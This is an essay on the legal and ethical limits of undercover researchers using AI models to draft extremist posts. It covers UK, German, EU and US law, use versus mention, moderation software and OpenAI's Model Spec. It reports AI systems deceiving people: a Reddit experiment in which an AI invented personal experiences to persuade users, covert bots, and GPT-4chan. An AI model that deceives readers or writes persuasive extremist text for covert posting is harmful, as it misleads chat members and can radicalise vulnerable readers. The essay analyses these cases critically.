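Researchers and journalists can usually keep and quote extremist material legally. Posting new extremist text for extremists to read is much riskier. Some laws have defences for research and journalism, but these mostly protect people who study such text or report on it. Approval from an editor or ethics committee doesn't make a post lawful.

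Suppose a researcher wants to join a chat run by supporters of a banned terrorist group. She has some of the group's magazines on her laptop and plans to quote them in an article. When a moderator asks what she thinks of the group, she has an AI model draft a few sentences of praise and posts them. Possessing the magazines, quoting them and posting the praise are separate acts, and the third could be illegal even if the first two are legal. The law also varies by country, and because the chat's members may live in several, she may need legal advice in more than one.

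### Possession and quotation in the United Kingdom

Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019 extended this to viewing such information online. The offence covers practical help, such as bomb-making instructions, so a purely ideological pamphlet usually falls outside it, but terrorist magazines often contain both ideology and practical instructions.

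A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act expressly includes academic research and work as a journalist. Other excuses can also count, so an analyst at a monitoring group could argue that her work is similar. But the person must have had the research or reporting purpose at the time. A reporter who downloads a bomb manual out of curiosity can't easily excuse it with an article she thought of later.

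This defence doesn't apply to passing the material on, which comes under section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006. That section covers anyone who distributes, lends or electronically sends a "terrorist publication" and either intends to encourage or assist terrorism or is reckless about doing so. A publication qualifies if a reasonable person would probably understand it as encouraging terrorism, or if it would be useful to terrorists and some readers would see this as its main purpose.

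The researcher's article is probably safe. Section 2 has a defence for someone who didn't intend to encourage terrorism, as long as the material neither expressed her views nor had her endorsement, and this was clear in all the circumstances. An article that quotes a magazine to criticise it should meet both conditions. But the defence covers only material that encourages terrorism, so she couldn't rely on it if she reprinted the bomb-making instructions. The defence would be much weaker if she forwarded the magazine to the chat without comment to make her account look active.

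### Encouraging terrorism and supporting a banned group

The researcher's message to the chat could fall under section 1 of the same Act, on encouraging terrorism, which has a maximum sentence of 15 years. Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, sets out the elements of the offence in *Explanation of offence* (2026). The defendant must have published a statement that a reasonable person would probably understand as encouraging members of the public to commit, prepare or instigate terrorism. Indirect encouragement counts, including glorifying past attacks in a way that readers could take as a call to copy them. Hall's example is circulating a picture of the man who murdered Muslims in Christchurch, New Zealand, and calling him a hero. The prosecution doesn't have to show that the statement encouraged anyone.

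The prosecution must prove intention or recklessness. The researcher doesn't intend to encourage anybody, but recklessness is harder for her to deny. Hall (2026), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, describes it as subjective, so the prosecution must show that she herself saw the risk. In English criminal law, people are reckless if they see a risk and take it when that is unreasonable. A researcher whose ethics application discusses the danger of encouraging readers can hardly claim that it never occurred to her. She would have to argue that the risk was small and that her research made it reasonable to take.

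Section 1 has the same defence as section 2 for statements that clearly don't express the defendant's views. She doesn't believe what she wrote, but she almost certainly can't show that this was clear, because she wrote the message to convince the moderator that she did believe it. Her notes and her instructions to the AI model may prove her real opinion, but nobody in the chat could see them. Hall knows of no reported case in which anyone has used this defence, so the courts haven't said how strictly they would read it.

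She might instead argue that she didn't publish to the public. According to Hall, "the public" includes any section of the public, and any group that people can join on conditions, such as paying a fee. A channel that anyone can join would count, but a private reply to one moderator probably wouldn't. A chat of forty vetted members is harder to classify, because a court could treat the vetting as a condition of entry or as evidence that the chat is private.

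Even if section 1 doesn't apply, praising a banned group can be a crime under the Terrorism Act 2000. Section 11 covers anyone who belongs or "professes to belong" to a banned organisation (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, *Terrorism and Protests*, 2023). A researcher who tells a moderator, as part of her cover story, that she is already a member may therefore commit an offence. Section 12 covers inviting support for a banned group, and expressing a supportive opinion while reckless about whether this will encourage the audience to support it. Prosecutors can bring a section 12 case without proving publication (Hall, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, 2025), so a private reply may be no safer than a public one. The researcher could argue that a moderator who already supports the group needs no encouragement, but that argument is weaker if newer members can read her answer.

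Neither section has an exemption for research or journalism. Prosecutors in England and Wales consider whether a prosecution is in the public interest, and they might well decide not to charge an academic over one cautious sentence, but she couldn't count on that when she posted.

The list of banned groups now includes some that exist mainly to produce propaganda. In 2024 the UK banned the Terrorgram Collective, which the government considered an entirely online group. Hall observes that people might strongly approve of Terrorgram's posts without knowing that an organisation was behind them. A researcher who has spent months studying the group couldn't claim not to know about the organisation.

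### Who is responsible for what the AI wrote?

Hall compares generative AI to other editing or copying software, because the person who publishes its text knows beforehand what it says. The researcher is therefore as responsible for her message as if she had typed every word. But Hall thinks someone who only converses with a chatbot, such as to ask for a draft, commits none of the propaganda offences, whatever she tells it, because she publishes nothing to another human being. She could still break section 58 if she obtained and kept attack instructions.

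The law is less straightforward when a chatbot posts by itself. Hall concludes that if a bot wrote terrorist propaganda on a platform such as Telegram, section 1 would apply to the person prompting it only if the prosecution could prove that this person could predict what it would write. Awkwardly for undercover work, someone who lets a bot run unsupervised may be harder to convict than a researcher who checks every message before it goes out, as a careful ethics committee would want, because the researcher has plainly published each one. But someone who had told the bot to praise a banned group would struggle to argue that its posts were unpredictable.

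The company that made the model is even less likely to be liable. Hall doubts that a developer would count as the publisher of what its customers post. The Serious Crime Act 2007 punishes people who assist others' crimes, though he says it is complicated and rarely used. It could apply to someone who built a model for terrorist propaganda and gave it directly to a user, intending to help. But he thinks making a general-purpose model that someone later misuses is too remote to make its developer a terrorist.

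### Hall's proposals for AI-generated extremism

Hall called for new laws in 2024, writing in the Telegraph that "only human beings can commit terrorism offences" and that it was hard to find a person responsible for what a chatbot wrote, according to the Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*. His longer analysis the following year was more cautious. He found existing law adequate for people who use AI to plan attacks or publish propaganda, and said there was little evidence that terrorist chatbots were already a problem. He still saw some benefit in acting early, particularly because isolated children might be susceptible to being radicalised by a chatbot.

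Hall's main suggestion was to make it an offence to make or supply a program specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. He thought this would cover most terrorist propaganda without labelling every offender a terrorist. British law already punishes people who make or supply hacking software for criminal use, without proof that anyone has been hacked. Hall considered a similar offence for AI designed to generate terrorist content, but foresaw "immense difficulties" in proving that anyone had designed a model for something so narrow. One version of that offence could also have caught a satirist experimenting with a chatbot.

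Such an offence could affect researchers who build their own models. A bot trained on neo-Nazi posts so that it can pass vetting may produce much the same text as one designed to stir up hatred, and a prosecutor and a researcher could easily disagree about what it was designed to do. Hall recognised that the offence might need a defence such as reasonable excuse, but he didn't draft one for research.

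Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, agrees that lawmakers should consider reform but describes terrorist chatbots as more a spectre than a reality. He criticises Hall for inferring too much from the popularity of sexual chatbots. Hall knew of only one case in which a chatbot had discussed planning an attack, that of a man who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill the Queen. Allen lists several more from 2025, including plots in which people used AI to help make explosives. In those cases AI mostly gave practical help, which existing law covers fairly well. Allen found only one confirmed case of a chatbot helping to radicalise someone towards violence.

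The Home Secretary replied in December 2025 in the Home Office's *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (2025). She agreed that terrorism law is difficult to apply to AI developers and promised to include Hall's recommendation in wider plans for AI legislation, but gave no draft or date. The government has also commissioned Hall to review section 1. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Terms of Reference* (2026) cover how the offence should work online and whether it needs changing. That review could matter more to undercover researchers than a new chatbot offence, since it might settle what "the public" means in a closed chat. Rupert Jones succeeds Hall in November 2026, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer's website*.

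### Germany

German law protects research and reporting more broadly. Section 86 of the Criminal Code bans spreading the propaganda of certain unconstitutional and terrorist organisations, and section 86a bans publicly using their symbols, including flags, slogans and forms of greeting. Neither applies if the act serves research, teaching, art, civic education, reporting on current or historical events, resistance to unconstitutional movements, or a similar purpose. Someone who keeps a pamphlet only to read it doesn't need the exemption, because section 86 punishes keeping such material only if the person intends to spread it.

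Germany's exemption depends on the purpose an act serves, so it could conceivably apply to an undercover post. A researcher might argue that typing a banned slogan to pass vetting serves her research or helps to resist an unconstitutional movement. She could still lose, because a court might find that a slogan posted among sincere members served their cause as well as hers. Her argument would not work under section 1 of the British Act, which requires her lack of belief to be clear to readers.

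Section 130, on incitement to hatred, tracks the distinction between quoting and speaking more closely. Its basic offence, which carries up to five years in prison, is inciting hatred or calling for violence against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, or another section of the population, in a way likely to disturb the public peace. The research exemption doesn't apply to this offence, but it does apply to the section's bans on spreading hateful material and denying the Holocaust. A historian can therefore reprint a Nazi pamphlet, but she can't rely on the exemption if she writes a new one that incites hatred. German intelligence officers are reportedly sometimes allowed to commit the basic offence while undercover, but researchers are not.

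Whether the researcher's message is a crime in Germany depends largely on its wording. A sentence admiring a group's discipline may break no law. The message becomes legally riskier if she includes the group's slogan, publicly approves of a murder, or tries to win recruits for a terrorist organisation. German law also punishes supporting the continued activity of a banned association, which can depend on how a message helps the group. German courts have sometimes held that posts in a small private chat don't count as spreading material, so the size of the audience matters here too.

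### The European Union

The EU's Terrorist Content Online Regulation is mainly about removing posts. Since June 2022, national authorities have been able to order a hosting service to take down terrorist content within an hour. The regulation exempts material shared with the public for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to counter terrorism, and requires an assessment of the true purpose. This exemption should protect the researcher's article. Her message in the chat also has a research purpose, but a platform employee reading it would see only praise for terrorists.

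The regulation probably doesn't apply to a vetted chat. Its preamble treats content in a group as public only if the group admits people automatically, without a human deciding whom to let in. A British court applying section 1 might still consider the same chat public. In any case, the regulation's exemption only affects removal, so it gives her no defence if a member state prosecutes her.

Hiding that the writer is an AI can also be a legal problem. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not the conversation is extremist.

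A researcher who reads an AI draft and posts it herself is still the person the members are talking to, so this duty probably doesn't apply to her message. That reasoning doesn't cover a chatbot that talks to members on its own. A newsroom that builds such a bot and puts it into service under its own name could count as the provider, even if someone else made the underlying model. Martha Root's bots operated on WhiteDate before the duty applied, but a similar project in the EU today would have to deal with it, which is a problem because an undercover bot is of little use if it tells members it is a bot.

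The Act makes an exception for systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, with safeguards for other people's rights. Police with a proper legal basis could therefore use a covert chatbot, but a newspaper investigating the same crime could not rely on the exception. The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. An academic might try to bring an undercover bot under that exclusion, although its drafters probably had in mind research on AI more than covert research on extremists. Breaking Article 50 can lead to an administrative fine of up to €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher.

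### The United States

American law depends much less on special exemptions, because the First Amendment protects most extremist speech whoever writes it. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of possible revenge against the government. It held that a state may punish advocacy of violence or lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. This rule normally protects an essay arguing that a race war would be justified some day, but it would not protect a message urging an armed crowd outside a mosque to attack now.

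The researcher's message easily passes this test, since she praises a group without urging anyone to act immediately. If the group is a domestic neo-Nazi organisation, she has probably committed no crime. The United States has no equivalent of the British power to ban a domestic group and punish people for expressing support for it.

Dealing with a foreign terrorist organisation on the government's list carries more legal risk. Knowingly giving such a group material support is a federal crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison in most cases. Material support includes money, equipment, services, expert advice and people to work under the group's direction. A second statute covers support for particular terrorist crimes, whether or not a listed group is involved. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld the ban on supporting listed groups even for people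 who wanted to teach them peaceful ways to settle disputes. The Court distinguished independent advocacy, which remains legal, from speech coordinated with a group or directed by it.

In the United States, a few sentences of praise from an infiltrator would probably count as independent speech, even if a moderator had asked for them. The legal risk grows if the moderator then gives her work, such as translating a statement or helping to run the channel, because that looks much more like a service to the organisation. Her good motive wouldn't be a defence, because the government need only prove that she knew what kind of group it was. There is no general exception for journalists or academics.

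### Breaking a platform's rules

A false account can break a platform's rules without breaking the law. Facebook expects people to use the name they go by in everyday life, so an account for an invented neo-Nazi violates its terms from the start. Reddit allows pseudonyms but lets individual forums ban bots. The usual penalty is losing the account, but a platform can also threaten to sue, as Reddit did after the University of Zurich's experiment.

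American researchers worried for years that breaking a website's terms might also be a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Some who wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles went to court over it. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington concluded that breaking a public website's terms in this way would not violate the Act. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and because it concerned public sites, it doesn't protect someone who steals a member's password to enter a closed forum.

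A platform's permission has little bearing on criminal law. Even if Telegram leaves a post online for years, its author can still be prosecuted in Britain or Germany. A researcher may also have broken her contract with the AI company whose model drafted the post, whether or not she was allowed to post it.

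## When does imitating extremists become producing propaganda?

An infiltrator produces propaganda when her text could win people to an extremist cause, or strengthen their commitment to it, and those people can't tell she is pretending. Her private beliefs make no difference to them. But a word of agreement has much less influence than an essay, so a lot of undercover writing falls between harmless imitation and propaganda. British terrorism law draws a similar line by providing a defence for statements that clearly don't express the defendant's views. Philosophers have long studied how a writer can include words without endorsing them, and their work helps explain why an infiltrator can't claim the same protection as someone who quotes.

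### Using words and mentioning them

"Jim went to Paris" uses the name "Jim" to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name to talk about the word itself (*Quotation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005). The same distinction applies to extremist text. A historian who writes that a slogan first appeared in a 1930s pamphlet mentions the slogan without using it.

The American logician W. V. Quine described a quotation as a single sign whose parts have no meaning of their own. In *Mathematical Logic* (1940), he argued that the name inside "'Cicero' has six letters" matters no more to the sentence than the verb "let" does to the word "letters".

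Davidson (1979), in *Quotation*, objected that on this view a quotation and the words inside it share only their spelling, and that it would be hard to explain how people understand quotations they have never seen before. He proposed that quotation marks work by pointing. Someone who holds up a fish and says "I caught this fish today" hasn't made the fish part of the English language, and someone who quotes a phrase likewise holds it up for others to look at.

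Davidson also showed that people can use and mention words at the same time. When he wrote that, according to Quine, quotation "has a certain anomalous feature", he used those words to report Quine's opinion and also showed that they were Quine's own. Newspapers do this when they quote part of a politician's sentence. Philosophers still disagree about how quotation works, but readers of an ordinary quotation can usually see that the writer is displaying someone else's words.

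### Fiction, mockery and slurs

Novelists aren't lying when they write false sentences, even without quotation marks. In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, the philosopher Searle (1975) compared a novel with a news report. A journalist who asserts something commits herself to its truth, should be able to give evidence for it and is supposed to believe it. A novelist pretends to assert things without taking on any of these commitments, which she can do because she and her readers share conventions about fiction. Nothing in the wording makes a text fictional, so the same sentence could appear in a novel or a newspaper.

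Searle distinguished between two ways of pretending. Someone who plays Richard Nixon in charades isn't trying to deceive anyone, but someone who poses as Nixon to get past the Secret Service is. Novelists pretend in the first way, but an infiltrator means to deceive, and her plan fails if the moderator realises that she is acting.

Searle also compared the text of a play to a recipe, because the playwright mainly gives actors directions for a pretence that they then perform. An AI model that drafts messages for a false account similarly gives the reporter lines to perform. But a playwright can expect the audience to know they are watching a play, while the people who receive the reporter's messages don't know that the reporter is pretending.

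People can also say things they don't mean to mock them. If a friend promised sunshine and you say "lovely weather" in a downpour, you are echoing her forecast to make fun of it. Sperber and Wilson (1981) explained irony this way, as a kind of mention, in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*. In another theory, which Wilson (2006) describes in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, an ironist pretends to speak seriously but expects her audience "to see through the pretence". An undercover reporter may privately think of her post as a parody of neo-Nazis, but if the group's members notice the parody, they will probably throw her out.

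Slurs are a difficult case because they can offend even in quotation marks. Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore concluded from this in 2013 that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, rather than because of what they mean. Philosophers who think that slurs have a derogatory meaning replied that a quoted word can still bring its meaning to mind. For example, few people can read "'Hitler' is a German surname" without thinking of the man, even though the sentence is only about the name. They added that a quoted slur usually offends much less than the same slur aimed at someone, which is hard to explain if the word is equally prohibited in both cases.

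Lepore later argued, in *Slurring Words, Slurring Articulations* (2022), for a different explanation, that particular spoken or written forms of a slur offend because they trigger negative associations. *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (Stojnić and Lepore, 2025) notes that merely producing a slur is often taboo. In *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs* (2025), Antony answers that a form offends because people recognise it as a form of a particular word.

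Under any of these theories, an analyst has a reason to describe a slur instead of printing it when a description would do. But offence is only part of the harm, because a slur can reinforce members' contempt for the targeted group even in a closed chat that nobody from that group reads.

### The argument that a covert post is real use

These distinctions suggest an argument about what an infiltrator does when she posts as a believer:

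1. Quotation works only if the audience can see it.
2. Readers of a forum can't see that an infiltrator's post is a pretence.
3. A text's power to persuade doesn't depend on whether its author is sincere.
4. Therefore a covert post is use for its readers, though it is pretence for its author.

The claim about quotation is too strong. Spoken sentences have no quotation marks, and writers sometimes use italics instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a view on which the speaker's intention decides what she is referring to, with or without quotation marks. An infiltrator could then claim that she only intended to mention extremist language. That would settle how philosophers should classify her words, but a 15-year-old reading them would not know her intention. Davidson's account treats quotation as a kind of pointing, which only works if the audience can see it. A safer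 claim is that quotation keeps readers from taking the words as the writer's own only if they can recognise it.

Most readers can't recognise the pretence because the infiltrator has worked hard to hide it. Some will be suspicious anyway, as regulars on 4chan were. A member who decides that an account belongs to the police will probably discount its posts, but others in the chat may still believe them. The infiltrator may reveal the truth when she publishes her article, but that could be months later, and by then someone may have copied her post to another forum.

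Whether persuasion depends on sincerity is partly an empirical question. In the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, an AI model invented personal experiences and its comments still changed people's minds, if the unreviewed figures are right. The premise therefore needs a small correction, because persuasion can depend on whether the writer seems sincere, and a good cover story makes an infiltrator seem so. For example, an argument against a new asylum hostel could be more convincing from someone who claims to live next door.

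A writer who argues well but doesn't believe in an extremist cause could produce more persuasive propaganda than any of its sincere members, many of whom write badly. Other nonbelievers may write poor propaganda. Pagan and colleagues found that ordinary chat models often get the hostility wrong, and readers may find the result flat.

The argument shows that readers encounter extremist language in use. Whether the post is also propaganda depends partly on the definition. If the word covers only text written to advance a cause, an infiltrator's essay would not qualify. But readers who thought the essay was sincere would respond the same way under either definition, so the narrower one does not reduce the risk to them.

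### Objections

Under Searle's account of assertion, an infiltrator who tells the chat that its ideology is right has really asserted it, even though she is only playing a member. A liar commits herself to the truth of what she says and breaks the rule that she should believe it, whereas a novelist never makes the commitment. The infiltrator is like a man who poses as a doctor and tells a patient to stop taking her pills. He has really given the advice, though he only pretended to be a doctor.

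Her insincerity matters when people judge her character. She doesn't hate the people she writes about, and she may be taking a personal risk to protect them. An editor or a court could reasonably treat her more leniently than a believer who wrote the same words. But her insincerity doesn't make the text any safer to read.

A better objection is that the readers are already convinced, so a reporter's post won't convert them. This objection is strong when the only reader is a moderator who has run the group for years, but much weaker when newcomers will read the answer too. Closed groups can include people who are lonely, curious or very young, like the children in the chat that Alexander Nabert's team studied. A friendly reply could also keep someone who was losing interest.

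An AI-written message can add to a group's propaganda even in a channel already full of extremist messages. The model may express the group's case more clearly than most members can, or come up with an argument that none of them had thought of. It can also write thousands of messages, each of which looks negligible. Yannic Kilcher defended GPT-4chan by arguing that one more message adds nothing. Nobody could measure the effect of one more "agreed" in a busy channel, but his defence assumes that the new message resembles the old ones.

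Some philosophers would reject this objection even if the message had no effect. *No Harm, Still Foul*, an article on the ethics of slurs, criticises earlier theories for concentrating on how audiences react, and argues that slurring is wrong independently of its effects. On that view, it would be wrong to use a slur among racists even if it changed nobody's mind. It is less clear how this applies to an infiltrator who feels no contempt for the people she insults. She could defend herself on that ground if the wrong lies in feeling contempt, but not if it lies in publicly treating a group as contemptible, which she has done whatever she feels.

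These objections do not refute the main argument, but they show that covert posts differ greatly in how much harm they can do. A vague reply to one hardened moderator and an original essay for a hundred newcomers both count as using extremist language, but the essay should be treated as more serious.

### The same paragraph in five places

Suppose an AI model writes a 150-word paragraph in the voice of a committed member of an extremist movement, arguing that a new asylum hostel proves the movement right. The paragraph contains no slurs or calls for violence, and its wording is the same wherever it appears.

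An analyst might print an AI-written extremist paragraph in a report on extremist rhetoric, with notes explaining which claims are false and how the text appeals to fear. Readers can see that she isn't endorsing it. Someone could still post the paragraph without the notes, so she should consider whether quoting half a sentence or describing the paragraph would be enough. If she wants to show how extremists argue, a genuine post would be better evidence than an invented one.

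A novelist might give the paragraph to a character at a family dinner, where his sister can answer him. Readers know that he is invented. But Searle noted that fiction can convey serious messages, and extremists have used it to do so. Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, admired *The Turner Diaries*, a 1978 novel by the American neo-Nazi William Pierce about a race war. Readers can admire a hero they know is invented, so the rest of the novel matters, including whether anyone in it has a good reply.

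Researchers might put AI-written extremist posts in a test set, a file of labelled examples for checking whether a classifier recognises extremist content. Hardly anyone would read these posts for their arguments. The danger comes from the size of the file, because a useful test set may need thousands of varied examples. If the file leaked, someone could delete the labels and have a large stock of posts ready to use. Researchers can reduce that risk by restricting access or by using posts that extremists have already published.

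A platform might include the paragraph in a training file for its moderators, who need to learn that polite writing can break the rules. The moderators know why they are reading it and are unlikely to mistake it for a colleague's opinion. A few examples should be enough. The company still has to consider their welfare, especially if they read such material all day.

In a live chat, an AI-written extremist paragraph appears under a member's name, with no label, no notes and no other character to answer it. Forty people may read it as the opinion of someone like them, then praise or forward it. Kilcher's critics likewise objected to how he deployed GPT-4chan, not to training a model on toxic text.

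The wording is identical in all five places, so an AI model can't use it to tell where its paragraph will end up. The person who asked for the paragraph can also change her mind. For example, a reporter who requests one for her article could paste it into the chat a minute later.

### Practical tests for a draft

One test is whether the text would work as propaganda if someone copied it without its context, since notes and disclaimers are easy to leave out. An explanation of what a slogan means would still be an explanation on another website, but the paragraph about the hostel would pass for a sincere post. The test is strict enough that a convincing villain's speech in a good novel would also fail it, so a text that fails needs more care but may still be acceptable to write.

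One test is whether the text adds an argument or only signals belonging. A member who reads "same here" learns that the writer is on his side, but he can repeat a well-made argument to his brother or use it to win over a colleague. The claim that one more message adds nothing is therefore weakest when the message contains such an argument.

One test is whether the text names a target or calls for action. Readers who are already persuaded may still need someone to tell them where to go. A single line with a person's name and address could do more harm than a long essay on racial theory, so it shouldn't be excused for being short.

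It matters who will read the message, which could be one moderator, forty vetted members or anyone with a link. It also matters whether the readers include children and whether new members will find the message months later. An infiltrator often can't be sure, and she should then assume the larger audience.

One factor is how much extremist text is produced. Two messages a month from a reporter are very different from the output of a chatbot that writes all day. The amount also matters before anything is posted, because someone who needs to answer one vetting question has little use for fifty versions of the answer unless she is preparing fifty accounts.

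An editor can check a draft for arguments, targets and calls to action by reading it, but she has to know the chat to judge who will see it. She also can't just add up the answers, because a call for violence should rule out a message even if only one person would read it, while a small audience may be a good reason to tolerate vague agreement.

### How the tests apply to the six kinds of request

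The table shows how the six kinds of request from the first section fare on the tests that depend mainly on wording. The audience and the amount of text can make any of these results more or less serious.

| Kind | If someone copied it elsewhere | New argument? | Target or call for action? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decoding | It would still read as an explanation | No | Only as something to explain | Mention |
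| 2. Advice on conduct | It would still read as advice | No | No | No extremist voice |
| 3. Biography and small talk | It would read as everyday chat | No | No | Deception without ideology |
| 4. Signals of membership | It could be meaningless or a short statement of belief | Sometimes | It shouldn't contain either | A matter of degree |
| 5. Original ideological posts | It would work as a sincere post | Usually | Sometimes | Propaganda if posted covertly |
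| 6. Recruitment or incitement | It would work as an appeal | Often | Yes | Propaganda at its most dangerous |

Decoding an extremist term is fairly clearly not propaganda. It can help someone deceive a group, but it gives the group nothing it can use to persuade others. A recruitment appeal fairly clearly is propaganda, because it is written to persuade and a false name on the account doesn't make it less persuasive. Small talk, such as a remark about football, isn't propaganda, but friendly conversation can keep a lonely man attached to a group, which is a reason to limit it.

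Signals of membership are the hard case because they can gradually become ideology, a few words at a time. Suppose a moderator asks the reporter why she has joined. She could say she wants to read for a while before saying much, agree with something he has just written, or state one of the movement's beliefs as her own, as Harry Shukman's persona "Chris" did. She could also explain why she holds that belief, or tell a moving story about how she came to hold it.

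Her answer becomes much more like propaganda once she gives a reason that another reader could adopt. A bare statement of belief still endorses the ideology, but it gives a doubtful member little to think about. A conversion story can be persuasive without a formal argument because readers may see their own lives in it. The vetting answer that the reporter in the first section asked for is therefore close to an original ideological post.

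The setting could still determine whether imitation becomes propaganda. If a researcher sends one cautious sentence to a moderator in private, few people will see it and he will probably forget it. On a forum where newcomers introduce themselves publicly, many others could read the same sentence. She may not know in advance whether her answer will be public, and a moderator can always paste a private answer into the group.

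### Can software apply these tests?

Anyone who runs a chatbot undercover would like software to check its messages, but software has long had trouble telling use from mention. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested software on counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or false claims. For example, someone who explains the medieval origins of an antisemitic claim has to mention the claim. GPT-4, then one of the best models, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation.

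When GPT-4 checked replies for misinformation, it wrongly flagged 25% of those that contained quotation marks and about 10% of those that didn't, perhaps because people tend to quote the most extreme wording directly. The researchers then explained the difference between quoting such language and using it, gave the model examples and told it to reason step by step. After that, it wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the replies to hate speech, down from about 9%, and caught nearly as much real hate speech as before.

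Those models are now old, but newer ones have related problems. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge texts separately for offensive wording, the author's hostile intention, and practical detail that someone could imitate. The models often flagged joking or quoted language for its wording, yet missed implied hostility and concrete harmful procedures. GPT-5.2 caught only a third of the comments with hostile intent in one public set, but 90% in a set compiled by OpenAI.

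Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, scored each text, and the researchers used fixed rules to turn its scores into verdicts. The verdicts on intention matched the original labels in OpenAI's set only 75% of the time, although a separate check with human annotators found substantial agreement. The pattern is still worrying for undercover work, because a filter with these weaknesses might block an analyst's quotation and let through a polite essay on why a minority should leave the country.

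Explaining a distinction to a model doesn't always help either. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) studied reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. It tested eight systems, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts labelled by people from the relevant communities. None reliably matched the community's judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Supplying definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

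The models differ, but the contrast with the counterspeech results may also arise because someone who challenges a hateful claim usually shows her disapproval in the text, and a model can learn to detect it. Whether a slur is affectionate often depends on who is speaking to whom, which the words alone may not reveal. An infiltrator deliberately removes every sign of disapproval from her post, so readers will take it as sincere. Software that protects those readers should therefore treat it like a sincere post.

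A newsroom could sensibly use software to search drafts for slurs, names and addresses, but a person would still need to judge whether a polite paragraph gives the group a new argument.

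## What do AI companies forbid, and what do their models do when asked?

AI companies restrict undercover writing through content rules, which limit what a model may write, and deception rules, which limit what customers may do with the text, even if it is harmless. A reporter who asks for an invented name, a job and some remarks about football probably breaks no content rule but may still break a deception rule. The OpenAI and Anthropic rules described here make no exception for undercover journalism or research. Models don't always follow such rules, and little public evidence shows how they respond to investigators.

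### What OpenAI lets its models write

OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how the company wants its models, including those behind ChatGPT, to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI tells them not to create content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence". Users and developers cannot switch this rule off. The models may still discuss violent extremist movements factually or critically, as in news reporting, historical analysis and education.

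OpenAI illustrates the rule with sample requests. In one, a user asks for a pamphlet to convince young people to join the terrorist group ISIS. The model should refuse, but it can offer to explain how such pamphlets tend to work, describe signs that someone is being drawn in, and suggest how families and teachers can respond. OpenAI also shows a bad answer, in which the model calls ISIS brutal, says it doesn't endorse the group's views, and then writes the pamphlet. OpenAI says this content is disallowed "even with a disclaimer".

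In another example, a user asks for propaganda that compares an ethnic group to parasites, and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The model may quote a line from a 1930s leaflet if it labels the line as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people, but quoting the line without criticism breaks the rule. OpenAI therefore lets its models mention extremist language but not use it.

OpenAI gives no example of an undercover request. But if a moderator asks an undercover reporter what she thinks of a violent movement, a convincing answer will usually praise it, and OpenAI's rule covers praise regardless of why she wants it.

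The rule covers only movements that promote violence. A separate rule forbids slurs and other language that demeans people for their race, religion or similar characteristics. The polite paragraph against a new asylum hostel, from the previous section, might break neither rule. OpenAI allows persuasive political writing for a broad audience, but not content designed to manipulate a particular group, such as men of a certain age. If someone asked for the paragraph without mentioning a neo-Nazi chat, a model could reasonably treat the request as ordinary politics.

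OpenAI announced a revised version of the document on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it also has a new section on using context carefully. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. The ban on extremist content therefore probably remains in substance, but researchers who rely on its exact wording would need to check the current text.

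### Can a model polish a post that the user wrote?

The reporter might write her own answer to the moderator and ask a model only to improve it. OpenAI lets its models translate, paraphrase, summarise or correct text that a user supplies, even when the result would ordinarily break some of its content rules. The company reasons that someone who already has a text gains little from a reworded version, and that simpler tools can translate or check spelling. But the model must not add disallowed content, fill in missing parts or refine dangerous details.

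It is unclear whether this allowance covers extremist text. It applies to what OpenAI calls restricted content, such as hazardous information and sensitive personal data, and sensitive content, such as erotica and gore. Mowshowitz's summary of an earlier version of the spec, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, gives the same examples. The extremism rule comes soon after the passage on sensitive content, so OpenAI may mean the allowance to cover extremist text too.

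If the allowance does apply, the model could correct the spelling in her draft. It probably couldn't make the draft sound more like a committed member wrote it, because it would have to add conviction, in-group language or arguments that she had left out. A paraphrase might be acceptable if it only rearranged what she wrote. Her good purpose would not widen the allowance, since OpenAI rules out any "good cause" exception and tells models not to add new disallowed material even for research that seems legitimate.

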